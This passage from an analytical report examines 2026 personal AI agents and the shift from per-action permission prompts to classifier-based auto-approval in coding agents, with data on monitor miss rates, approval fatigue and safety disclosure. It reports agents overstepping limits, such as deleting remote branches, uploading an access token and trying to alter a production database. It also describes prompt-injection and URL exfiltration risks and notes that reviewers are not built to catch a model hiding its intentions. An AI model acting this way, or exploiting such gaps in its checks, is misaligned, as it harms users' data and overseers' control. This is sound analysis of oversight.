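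By July, Google had its own hosted agent, Gemini Spark, which could use Google services including Calendar, Drive and Maps. While looking for Google's plan to deal with prompt injection, Willison found that Google said the agent ran on "Antigravity", which was confusing because four different programming tools had that name at the time.

By then much of the demand came from outside programming. Coding made up 8.7% of Cowork sessions in the usage data Anthropic released in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork breaks off the laptop and onto your phone*.

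### Muse, Dots and Duet

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026 and offered it free to anyone in the United States, with paid plans for heavier use. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine and browser in Meta's cloud, and the user can message it through WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can book travel, negotiate a bill and keep working towards a goal after the user closes the app. It also makes suggestions unprompted. If the user saves a recipe video on Instagram, for example, Muse can turn it into a grocery list.

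OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September and Anthropic with Claude Duet on 21 October. Duet sends a short summary each morning of the most important items in the user's connected apps, and interrupts during the day only if something needs attention. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes it as a product for professionals and small business owners.

| Agent | Where it runs | What it can reach | Starts work unasked? | What needs approval | Who can get it |
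|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The user's own computer | Whatever the user allows | Yes | Largely up to the user | Anyone, free |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer; also Anthropic's servers since July | Chosen folders, connected apps and, since March, the screen | On a schedule the user sets | Control of the computer, as of March | Paying subscribers |
| Muse | Meta's cloud | A browser and connected apps | Yes | Sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases | Anyone in the US, free for basic use |
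| Dots | OpenAI's cloud | A browser and more than 4,000 apps | Yes, but unasked research is read-only | Sensitive actions, subject to the user's rules | Pro, Business and Enterprise in September; Plus and Europe in December |
| Claude Duet | A service the user reaches by phone or web | Connected apps | Yes | Actions on the user's behalf | US Pro and Max subscribers, by waitlist |

The three autumn products have similar safeguards. In each, the agent can use a password without seeing it, and separate software checks what the agent is about to do. Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, on the same virtual machine. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel asks the user when necessary. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* adds that Sentinel distinguishes between reading and writing.

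The developers could have reached similar designs without imitation because they faced the same problem. An agent that works while its user is asleep can't ask about every step, so its developer has to let it act freely, make it wait, or have something else check its actions. Anthropic had also already built its checker for other Claude products, and Duet reuses it.

Anthropic says Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf, but also that its automatic checker approves actions. Both can be true if the checker handles routine steps and the user decides the important ones. How much the user controls would then depend largely on which steps count as routine.

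### How Dots separates looking from acting

When nobody has asked for anything, a Dot can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, but this research is read-only, as Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, explains. Anything it does as a result goes through a further check. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a case that shows the difference:

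1. The Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. This only requires reading a receipt and a shop's website.
2. It reads the shop's price-match policy to find out whether the user can get the difference back.
3. It tells the user and proposes a refund request. So far nothing has changed in any of the user's accounts.
4. The user approves, and only then does the Dot start the request.

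Users can also write Custom Rules about what a Dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists these rules separately from the check before a Dot acts, so a user who writes a careless rule may still have some protection if the check recognises the problem.

The split is sensible because a mistaken search does much less harm than a mistaken purchase. It also lets OpenAI advertise an agent that works unasked while limiting what it can do. But reading also carries risks. A Dot that reads the user's email overnight may come across a prompt injection while nobody is watching. Opening a web page also sends a request to the site's operator, and an attacker may be able to hide stolen data in the address, much as in the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A read-only rule therefore has to restrict which pages the agent opens as well as which buttons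 it presses.

Websites can also limit what agents do. Amazon has blocked shopping agents, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts while disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Amazon has a reasonable interest in knowing whether software is placing an order, but it also earns money from advertisements that an agent would ignore. If large shops keep agents out, a user's permission won't be enough for an agent to buy from them.

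### Why an agent would start work unasked

Most of the people who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025 stopped using it, reportedly because they didn't know what to do with it. An agent that suggests its own tasks avoids this problem. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) says she was one of the biggest sceptics about agents and had hardly any use for them until a Dot began sending observations that "honestly amazed" her, though she had done nothing except set it up. This is one reporter's experience, but she is the kind of user that ChatGPT agent lost.

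OpenAI had the idea of agents that act without being asked well before Muse. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview about ChatGPT agent, Isa Fulford said that the user still had to start every task, and that in future an agent should do things "without you having to even ask". Developers had a reason besides competition to build these agents, because earlier ones hadn't attracted enough users.

Agents that do work nobody requested are expensive to run. Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI had limited the first release because Dots needed a lot of computing power and because the company wanted to learn how people used them. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers at no extra cost, which it credited to improvements in efficiency. European users also got access, after a delay that Ortiz attributes to regulatory approvals.

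OpenAI made Dots available to Enterprise customers by default. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, this started on 18 November unless an administrator opted out, though Ortiz gives the date as 13 January. Each employee still has to create a Dot and connect apps to it.

### Whether the autumn launches were reactions

The press presented the autumn's new agents as responses to rivals' products. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, called Dots "an answer to Meta's Muse", which had topped the download charts. Bonifacic (2026) used the same word in the headline *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. Dots launched 21 days after Muse, and Duet launched 22 days after Dots.

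Three weeks is too short to build a product like Dots from nothing, but OpenAI already had cloud agents that worked while users were offline, tasks that started by themselves, and OpenClaw's creator. It announced Dots at its annual developer conference, whose date it would have set well before Muse came out. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The launch went ahead less than a day after the company delayed a newer model over safety concerns, as TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) noted.

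Muse had also been in development for a long time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that a week before Muse launched, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said a model update would help with the personal agents Mark Zuckerberg had discussed on earnings calls.

Those earnings calls also weaken the argument from short gaps between launches. Before Muse launched, OpenAI and Anthropic could already know that Meta was building a personal agent, and everyone could see OpenClaw's success from January. A company can race against a product it expects, and in that case we can learn very little from the length of the gap. Wang called Meta's updated model "very competitive" with the leading ones, but that remark doesn't explain why Meta built the agent or chose its launch date.

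Duet looks a little more like a response to Muse than Dots does. Anthropic opened it as a research preview with a waitlist, as a company might if it wanted to be seen in a market before it was ready to serve it. It also built Duet partly from existing components, including its password handling and its defences against prompt injection, so it could have moved quickly. But Anthropic designed Duet around Claude Opus 5.5, which it released only on 22 September, and paid an outside firm to try to break in. Waiting for the model would explain an October launch about as well as Muse does, and a waitlist is also a normal way to limit the harm from an agent that reads people's email.

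Competition is clearer in who got the products and at what price. Meta gave Muse away to attract a mass audience, while OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans. Each then moved towards the other's customers. On the morning that OpenAI announced Dots, Meta connected Muse to tools that small businesses use, and nine weeks later OpenAI opened Dots to its cheaper plan. OpenAI's explanation that greater efficiency allowed this may well be true, since it had said from the start that computing was the constraint, but a free rival would have made it more eager to use the savings to widen access.

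Despite the competition, these companies still required users to approve the riskiest actions at launch. Meta was selling to people with little patience for setup, so it had the most to gain from an agent that never interrupted, but Muse still had to ask before sending an email or buying anything. OpenAI also required approval when it added purchases to ChatGPT for American Plus subscribers in December.

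## From asking permission to automatic approval, 2025 to 2026

Muse and Dots still ask before they buy anything, as Operator did in January 2025, but coding agents now ask for approval less often. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked new users to approve nearly every command and file edit. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, a second model now makes most of those approval decisions.

Competition may not explain the change, because Anthropic had other reasons to drop the permission prompts. Users disliked them, and the company had evidence that they did little good.

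### Prompts, rules and sandboxes

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes the old default. Claude Code asked for approval of every file edit and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's command line), so a user could start a large task but couldn't walk away from it. Anthropic offered three ways to get fewer prompts:

- An allow-rule approves a type of action in advance, such as running the project's tests.
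- A sandbox lets the harness run commands without asking. Anthropic considered sandboxes safe but awkward, because users have to configure each new tool.
- A third setting skips all the checks. Anthropic named it "dangerously-skip-permissions" and recommends it only for isolated machines.

Many users chose the riskier options. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which is close to allowing everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues similarly found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had approved all commands beginning with "python".

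People who see dozens of prompts a day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. It's older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may also reflect pressure to deliver work, and that developers shouldn't take them as a sign that the user wants the system to decide in future.

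### Deleted branches and lost files

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches in the remote repository, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In other logged cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness.

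Users outside the labs have lost data too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval without any reviewer. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. A few reports fell into both groups. These figures don't measure how often agents destroy data, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

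### How a second model approves an action

Auto mode replaces the user's click with a decision by another model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. At launch, it worked roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes an action. If it only reads files, or edits files inside the project, the harness lets it go ahead, since the user can review those edits later.
2. The harness sends most other actions, including shell commands, to the classifier, along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action.
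3. The classifier makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the action again, this time reasoning in text.
4. If the classifier approves, the action runs. If not, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and asks the user.

The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Its default rules cover more than 20 kinds of dangerous action, such as mass deletion and sending private data elsewhere. Anything the agent decides to do by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches wouldn't cover deleting a batch of them.

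The second look in step 3 makes the product much less annoying. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second look also let through more dangerous actions. On 52 real overeager actions, the share that the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine actions.

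Anthropic could therefore have released a reviewer that missed far fewer overeager actions but raised about 20 times as many false alarms. Few users would have kept it switched on, and some would have gone back to skipping every check, so Anthropic's choice is defensible. Still, the miss rate reflects both the limits of the technology and a decision about how much interruption customers will accept.

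### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April 2026, about a month after auto mode. It relies more on the sandbox. Codex can already read files, edit the project and run commands inside the sandbox without asking, and the second model reviews only requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
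|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. OpenAI says Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often.

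The table doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. On artificial tests of overeager behaviour, the reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of cases. If it did equally well in real use, and all seven refusals were right, it would have let through slightly less than one dangerous action in the 10,000, or about 75 per million. That rate matters more for a large company than for one programmer, because the company's agents could reach a million actions fairly quickly.

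OpenAI's staff also work under tighter limits than many customers. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company requires the sandbox and doesn't give Codex open-ended internet access. A customer with looser settings might send the reviewer a different mix of requests, and a mistaken approval could do more damage.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model deliberately hiding its intentions. They expect to need other methods for that, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

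### How the defaults changed

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 23–27 March | Anthropic | Releases auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview |
| Late April | OpenAI | Adds Auto-review to Codex as an option |
| 18–22 May | Anthropic | Brings auto mode to the Pro plan |
| 22 May | Cursor | Stops offering new users "Ask Every Time" |
| 29 May | Cursor | Makes its own Auto-review the recommended default |
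| 14 August | Anthropic | Makes auto mode Claude Code's default on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic | Announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps the following week |

Anthropic initially described auto mode as a middle ground between approving every file edit and skipping all checks. Auto mode reached the Pro plan two months later, as Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) records. The October change extended beyond programming to most Claude apps, though again only on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In November, Anthropic also made automatic review the default when its setup tool creates a Managed Agent, an agent that developers build on its platform.

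Anthropic's advice loosened along with the defaults. In March it recommended auto mode for use in isolated environments. Its *Choose a permission mode*, updated after the August change, does not list isolation as necessary, though it says a sandbox adds protection.

Cursor combines a sandbox with a second model. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, known-safe actions run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Users can still approve every action themselves by choosing the "Allowlist" mode and leaving the list empty. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, because each has its own machine.

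A user who accepted both companies' defaults in May would probably have seen far fewer prompts from Codex than from Claude Code, although Codex's documented settings looked more conservative. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed the user as the default reviewer and network access as off. But Codex already ran most actions in its sandbox without asking, while Claude Code in its manual mode asked about nearly everything except reading. Only Anthropic later made automatic review the default.

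The coding agent in Android Studio, Google's program for building Android apps, still asks the user for permission. *Manage agent permissions* explains that the user can allow an action once or always, and that simple commands for listing or searching files run without a prompt if the agent already has permission to read those files.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's strongest evidence for the August change is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permissions.

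Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

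This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the statistic Anthropic puts first, that users approve 97% of permission prompts. We should expect a high approval rate if nearly all the prompts are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, and that rate alone doesn't show that it is failing to check them properly.

The experiment has weaknesses, most of which favour auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by clicking "allow". A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably look more carefully, but would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. That seems a lot to expect from someone who has already seen 50 prompts that day.

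The commands may also have been unusually easy for auto mode to catch. A command that researchers insert into a session probably has little to do with the user's request, and the classifier checks for that mismatch. An overeager action is harder to catch because it serves the user's goal. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised.

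With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Auto mode's 11% miss rate in the tester study falls within this range, so the two results don't show whether auto mode improved between March and August. The 52 cases also don't show whether people would have done better, because Anthropic collected some of them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action.

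### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded the harm in each, and harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

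Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, and there is reason to think the manual sessions were riskier to begin with. Anthropic recommends manual review for important changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, the most dangerous work ends up in the manual group, which makes manual approval look worse than it is.

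Anthropic also published results on prompt injection from tests it commissioned in July. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks, ten times each, on the two companies' agents. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with all its checks turned off, so nearly all of Claude's advantage came from the model, not the reviewer. The reviewer made more difference to Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it.

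Outside testers have also found actions that auto mode failed to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, found some before the August change, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports others. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond ambiguous requests.

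Whether auto mode is safer depends on what it replaces. When Anthropic first explained how auto mode works, it said the mode was a substantial improvement for someone who skips all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August change moved people who had never changed the default and were still getting prompts, a group that mostly fits neither description. People who had chosen to skip checks kept their setting, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Anthropic's case for the change therefore depends on the claim that the people it moved weren't really reading the prompts, and the tester study is the main evidence for that.

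I would add one more consideration to the comparison, which is volume.

Auto mode let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, because if users have their agents do eight times as much, about as many dangerous commands will run as before. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, though that doesn't mean it does nine times as much work.

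### Whether fewer prompts would do as well

A company could instead keep people in charge but ask them less often, and about things they can judge. Some of Anthropic's own figures support this. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People evidently read the plans, though they probably reject many of them because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

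*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for agents to ask permission less often. It models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that a system can be less safe when it asks more often. The reviewers are hypothetical, but the testers' decline from 17% to 5% follows the pattern the model assumes.

But the tester study also suggests that fewer prompts wouldn't be enough. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could build up, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. The prompts would also have to be more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a bare command on a single line.

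*Shall We Approve?* tests a possible remedy, which is to run the command in a sandbox first and then show the approver what changed. A typical report was under one kilobyte, compared with more than 60 for the full record. The approver in these tests was a model, and it took no longer to decide. A person could probably use such a report too, since someone who can't follow a long command would still understand that it had deleted three tables from a database.

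Nobody seems to have run the most useful comparison, between auto mode and a handful of well-explained prompts given to programmers working on their own projects. Until someone does, the best guess is that combining the two would work better than either alone. A model can screen hundreds of routine actions without tiring, and a person can decide the few that are hard to undo. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, does something similar by letting auto mode handle most actions but not messages to other people.

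Users don't always get such a choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to a stream of prompts was an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over. This somewhat understates users' control over the coding agents, since both Claude Code and Cursor let them add their own rules for the reviewer.

### Watching instead of approving

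Anthropic made a different argument against approving every action in its February 2026 study of how people use its agents. It found that experienced users tended to watch and step in instead of checking each step, so it advised policymakers not to require approval for every action. It argued that this requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The study also found that Claude often stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. These questions are closer to the well-placed prompts that critics want, although Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

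Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This may be true, but Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in the conclusion, and the success rates came from Claude's own grading of the sessions.

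The argument also depends on the user watching the agent. Six months later, Anthropic was promoting auto mode with the story of Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. On overnight jobs, the user is asleep and can't interrupt, so the classifier and any sandbox are the only protection until the work is finished. Evidence that experienced users supervise agents well therefore has little relevance to these jobs.

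### User demand and competition

Users wanted fewer approval prompts, and would have even if developers had not been competing. Zhou had begun building his own version of auto mode before Anthropic released it. His software sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90%, and passed the rest to a person. At least 19 unofficial extensions worked around the approval prompts in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and the two most popular each had more than 250,000 downloads.

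Some users didn't want the change. In *Run mode not respected*, a Cursor user complained that a box for turning on Auto-review was already ticked when the agent asked to run a command, so approving one command changed the setting for all of them. Another made the same complaint in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, and a reply there described the modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard boundary". Claude Code's prompts also began to include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. The number of people using automatic approval therefore doesn't reliably measure how many actively wanted it.

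Developers have more reason to meet users' demands when they have competitors, because annoyed customers can switch. A user on Google's developer forum came close to threatening this in *Zero-Approval "Fast Mode" for Iterative Agent*, complaining that Antigravity's frequent approval requests made it much slower than the Autopilot mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

The timing also fits competition. Three companies released very similar features within ten weeks, and Cursor gave its version the same name as OpenAI's. Cursor's *3.6 · Changelog* advertised it as letting the agent "work for longer with fewer approval prompts". But all three companies had the same problem, and by then they could all use models cheap and accurate enough to review actions. Zhou's prototype shows that the idea was fairly obvious. None of the companies named a rival as its reason for releasing the feature.

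Anthropic had its own commercial reason, since it was selling models for long tasks and permission prompts interrupt them. It reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though early adopters may have been more productive anyway. But on subscription plans, Anthropic pays for much of the extra computing, and in August it also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier. Anthropic would have little reason to bear those costs unless doing so helped it win or keep customers, which is some evidence that competition influenced the default setting as well as the feature itself.

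Developers could resist the competitive pressure to automate approval. OpenAI introduced Auto-review as an option and, according to 9to5Mac, at one point withheld automatic approval from its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams first, and left it optional for Enterprise customers so that their administrators had time to review the change. Those customers could also switch to a rival, but they had security staff whose job was to object to risky changes.

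## Release dates, safety testing and disclosure, 2025 to 2026

It is hard to find out whether a rival's launch made a company release an agent early or test it less, because companies keep their schedules private. Outsiders mostly have only the launch dates.

### Launches that fall close together

In July 2026 Anthropic began moving Cowork to the cloud, and two days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. Companies that launch products often will sometimes do so within days of each other even if they ignore each other's plans, so the timing alone does not show that they were racing.

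Suppose two companies each launch 12 products a year on random days. The first company's launches occupy 12 of the 365 days, so any one launch by the second misses them all with probability 1 − 12/365, or about 96.7%. The chance that all 12 miss is

(1 − 12/365)^12 ≈ 0.67,

so the companies share at least one launch day in about 33% of years. Slightly different assumptions make a coincidence much more likely.

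| What counts as a match | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| Two companies launch on the same day | 33% |
| The same, if they launch only on working days (about 250 a year) | 45% |
| Any two of three companies launch on the same day | 70% |
| Two companies launch within two days of each other | 86% |

The July pair belongs in the last row, where chance alone would produce at least one match in most years. Longer gaps are even less informative. Dots came out 21 days after Muse, but a company with 12 randomly timed launches a year would release something in the 21 days after any given date about half the time.

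Dots and Muse were both always-on personal agents, and close release dates are rarer between similar products than between any two products. The timing may therefore be more significant, but that argument depends mostly on the products' similarity, which similar models or similar customers could also explain.

A shared launch date is some evidence that companies timed their launches against each other. If companies that did so would share a date in 90% of years, a shared date is 2.7 times as likely under deliberate timing as under chance. That would raise an initial 50% probability of deliberate timing to about 73%. But even deliberate timing may be harmless, since a company with a finished product can move its announcement by a day to spoil a rival's publicity without losing any testing. To make agents less safe in this way, competition would have to cut days or weeks from testing.

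### Dates that moved

A better method is to check whether a company changed a release date it had set before its rival acted. Bloomberg's sources expected Operator in January 2025, and it was released that month. Apple missed its own date for Siri by more than a year. In 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra and gave up an October date for its next model. Almost every well-documented change was a delay. The main exceptions came from companies that hurried out business-friendly agents after OpenClaw, but their original dates aren't public.

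The public record would contain more safety delays than rushed launches even if rushed launches were more common, because companies have good reason to announce that they postponed a launch for safety and to keep quiet about dropping a week of tests to beat a rival. The record therefore doesn't show that companies rarely rush.

### Late and missing safety reports

A company that launches a product before publishing its system card probably cared more about the release date than about the card, and may have rushed safety testing as well.

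OpenAI released deep research before publishing its system card. In April 2025 it launched GPT-4.1 without one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 wouldn't get a card because it was "not a frontier model".

The reply makes some sense for dangers that depend on raw capability, because a weaker model adds little risk once a stronger one is available. It is less convincing for agents. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1's programming scores, and an agent can delete the wrong files even if it runs on a model that isn't its developer's best.

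The same week, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. Removing a test leaves less to do before a launch, whatever the motive. But this was an announced policy change about propaganda, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI cut an agent's tests to meet a release date. Anthropic loosened its rules in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

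A company can finish its tests and then take weeks to write them up, so a late system card doesn't prove that testing was late. Publishing on time doesn't prove that the tests were thorough. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was at least publishing safety reports for its main models on launch day. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which also covered Dots, came out on 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Competition over agents had grown a great deal since early 2025, so if competition was delaying safety reports, the effect should have been visible in these releases.

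### What the makers of 30 agents disclosed

OpenAI is unusual in publishing this much. The broadest survey of the rest of the market is the AI Agent Index that Staufer and colleagues compiled at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that met three sets of conditions:

- **Agency.** The product had to reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside the chat, and cope with loosely specified requests.
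- **Impact.** It needed substantial public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments.
- **Practicality.** The public had to be able to get it, set it up without engineering skills, and use it for general work. This excluded GitHub Copilot as a coding tool but let in Claude Code, which can do other jobs through code.

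The researchers studied 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. They recorded 45 facts about each, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but 23% replied and only four sent substantive comments.

| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
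| No public information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |

ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use were the four agents with their own system cards, although the researchers count only two in a case study. A developer that builds an agent on GPT or Claude can cite OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests of the model, but those tests didn't include the developer's own harness.

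Browser agents had the least supervision and were among the least documented. Staufer and colleagues rated them at levels 4 and 5, and found that users of two, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, couldn't easily step in once a task had started. Other browser agents stopped for logins and payments. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety evaluation of Comet.

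The Index records only what companies published, so Perplexity may have tested Comet carefully without releasing the results. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents themselves, so a well-documented product could still be less safe than an undocumented one, and buyers have no way to tell which is safer.

A company's size and the habits of its industry seem to explain its safety disclosure better than competitive pressure does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competed most closely and published the most. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight of the Index's safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in just one. For business platforms, 66% of the safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. The makers of business platforms tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates.

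Competition could still be making every company disclose less than it otherwise would. The Index can't show whether this is happening, because it covers a single date and the 2024 edition used different selection rules.

### Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The research organisation Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic's stated reason was therefore at least partly sound, and the company temporarily gave up potential sales of its best model.

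In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after internal tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI uses this label for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

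OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI's phased release of GPT-6 Astra is fairly good evidence that a safety threshold can slow a company in the middle of a race. OpenAI was under considerable pressure at the time. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the company as trying to regain the initiative, and OpenAI advertised Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Semafor also compares the phased release to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April, OpenAI would have found it harder to justify holding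 anything back in August.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's caution. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that "pacing the frontier" means labs taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because someone makes them, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that measure, 27 days could be generous or far too short, depending on what the tests needed. Axios doubted the caution would last, noting that it would depend partly on market pressure and that several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left.

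Both companies also limited the sales they lost to the restrictions, since a company can withhold a model's dangerous abilities and still sell the rest. Most customers want an agent to write code or prepare documents, and they lose little if it can't break into a bank's computer systems.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

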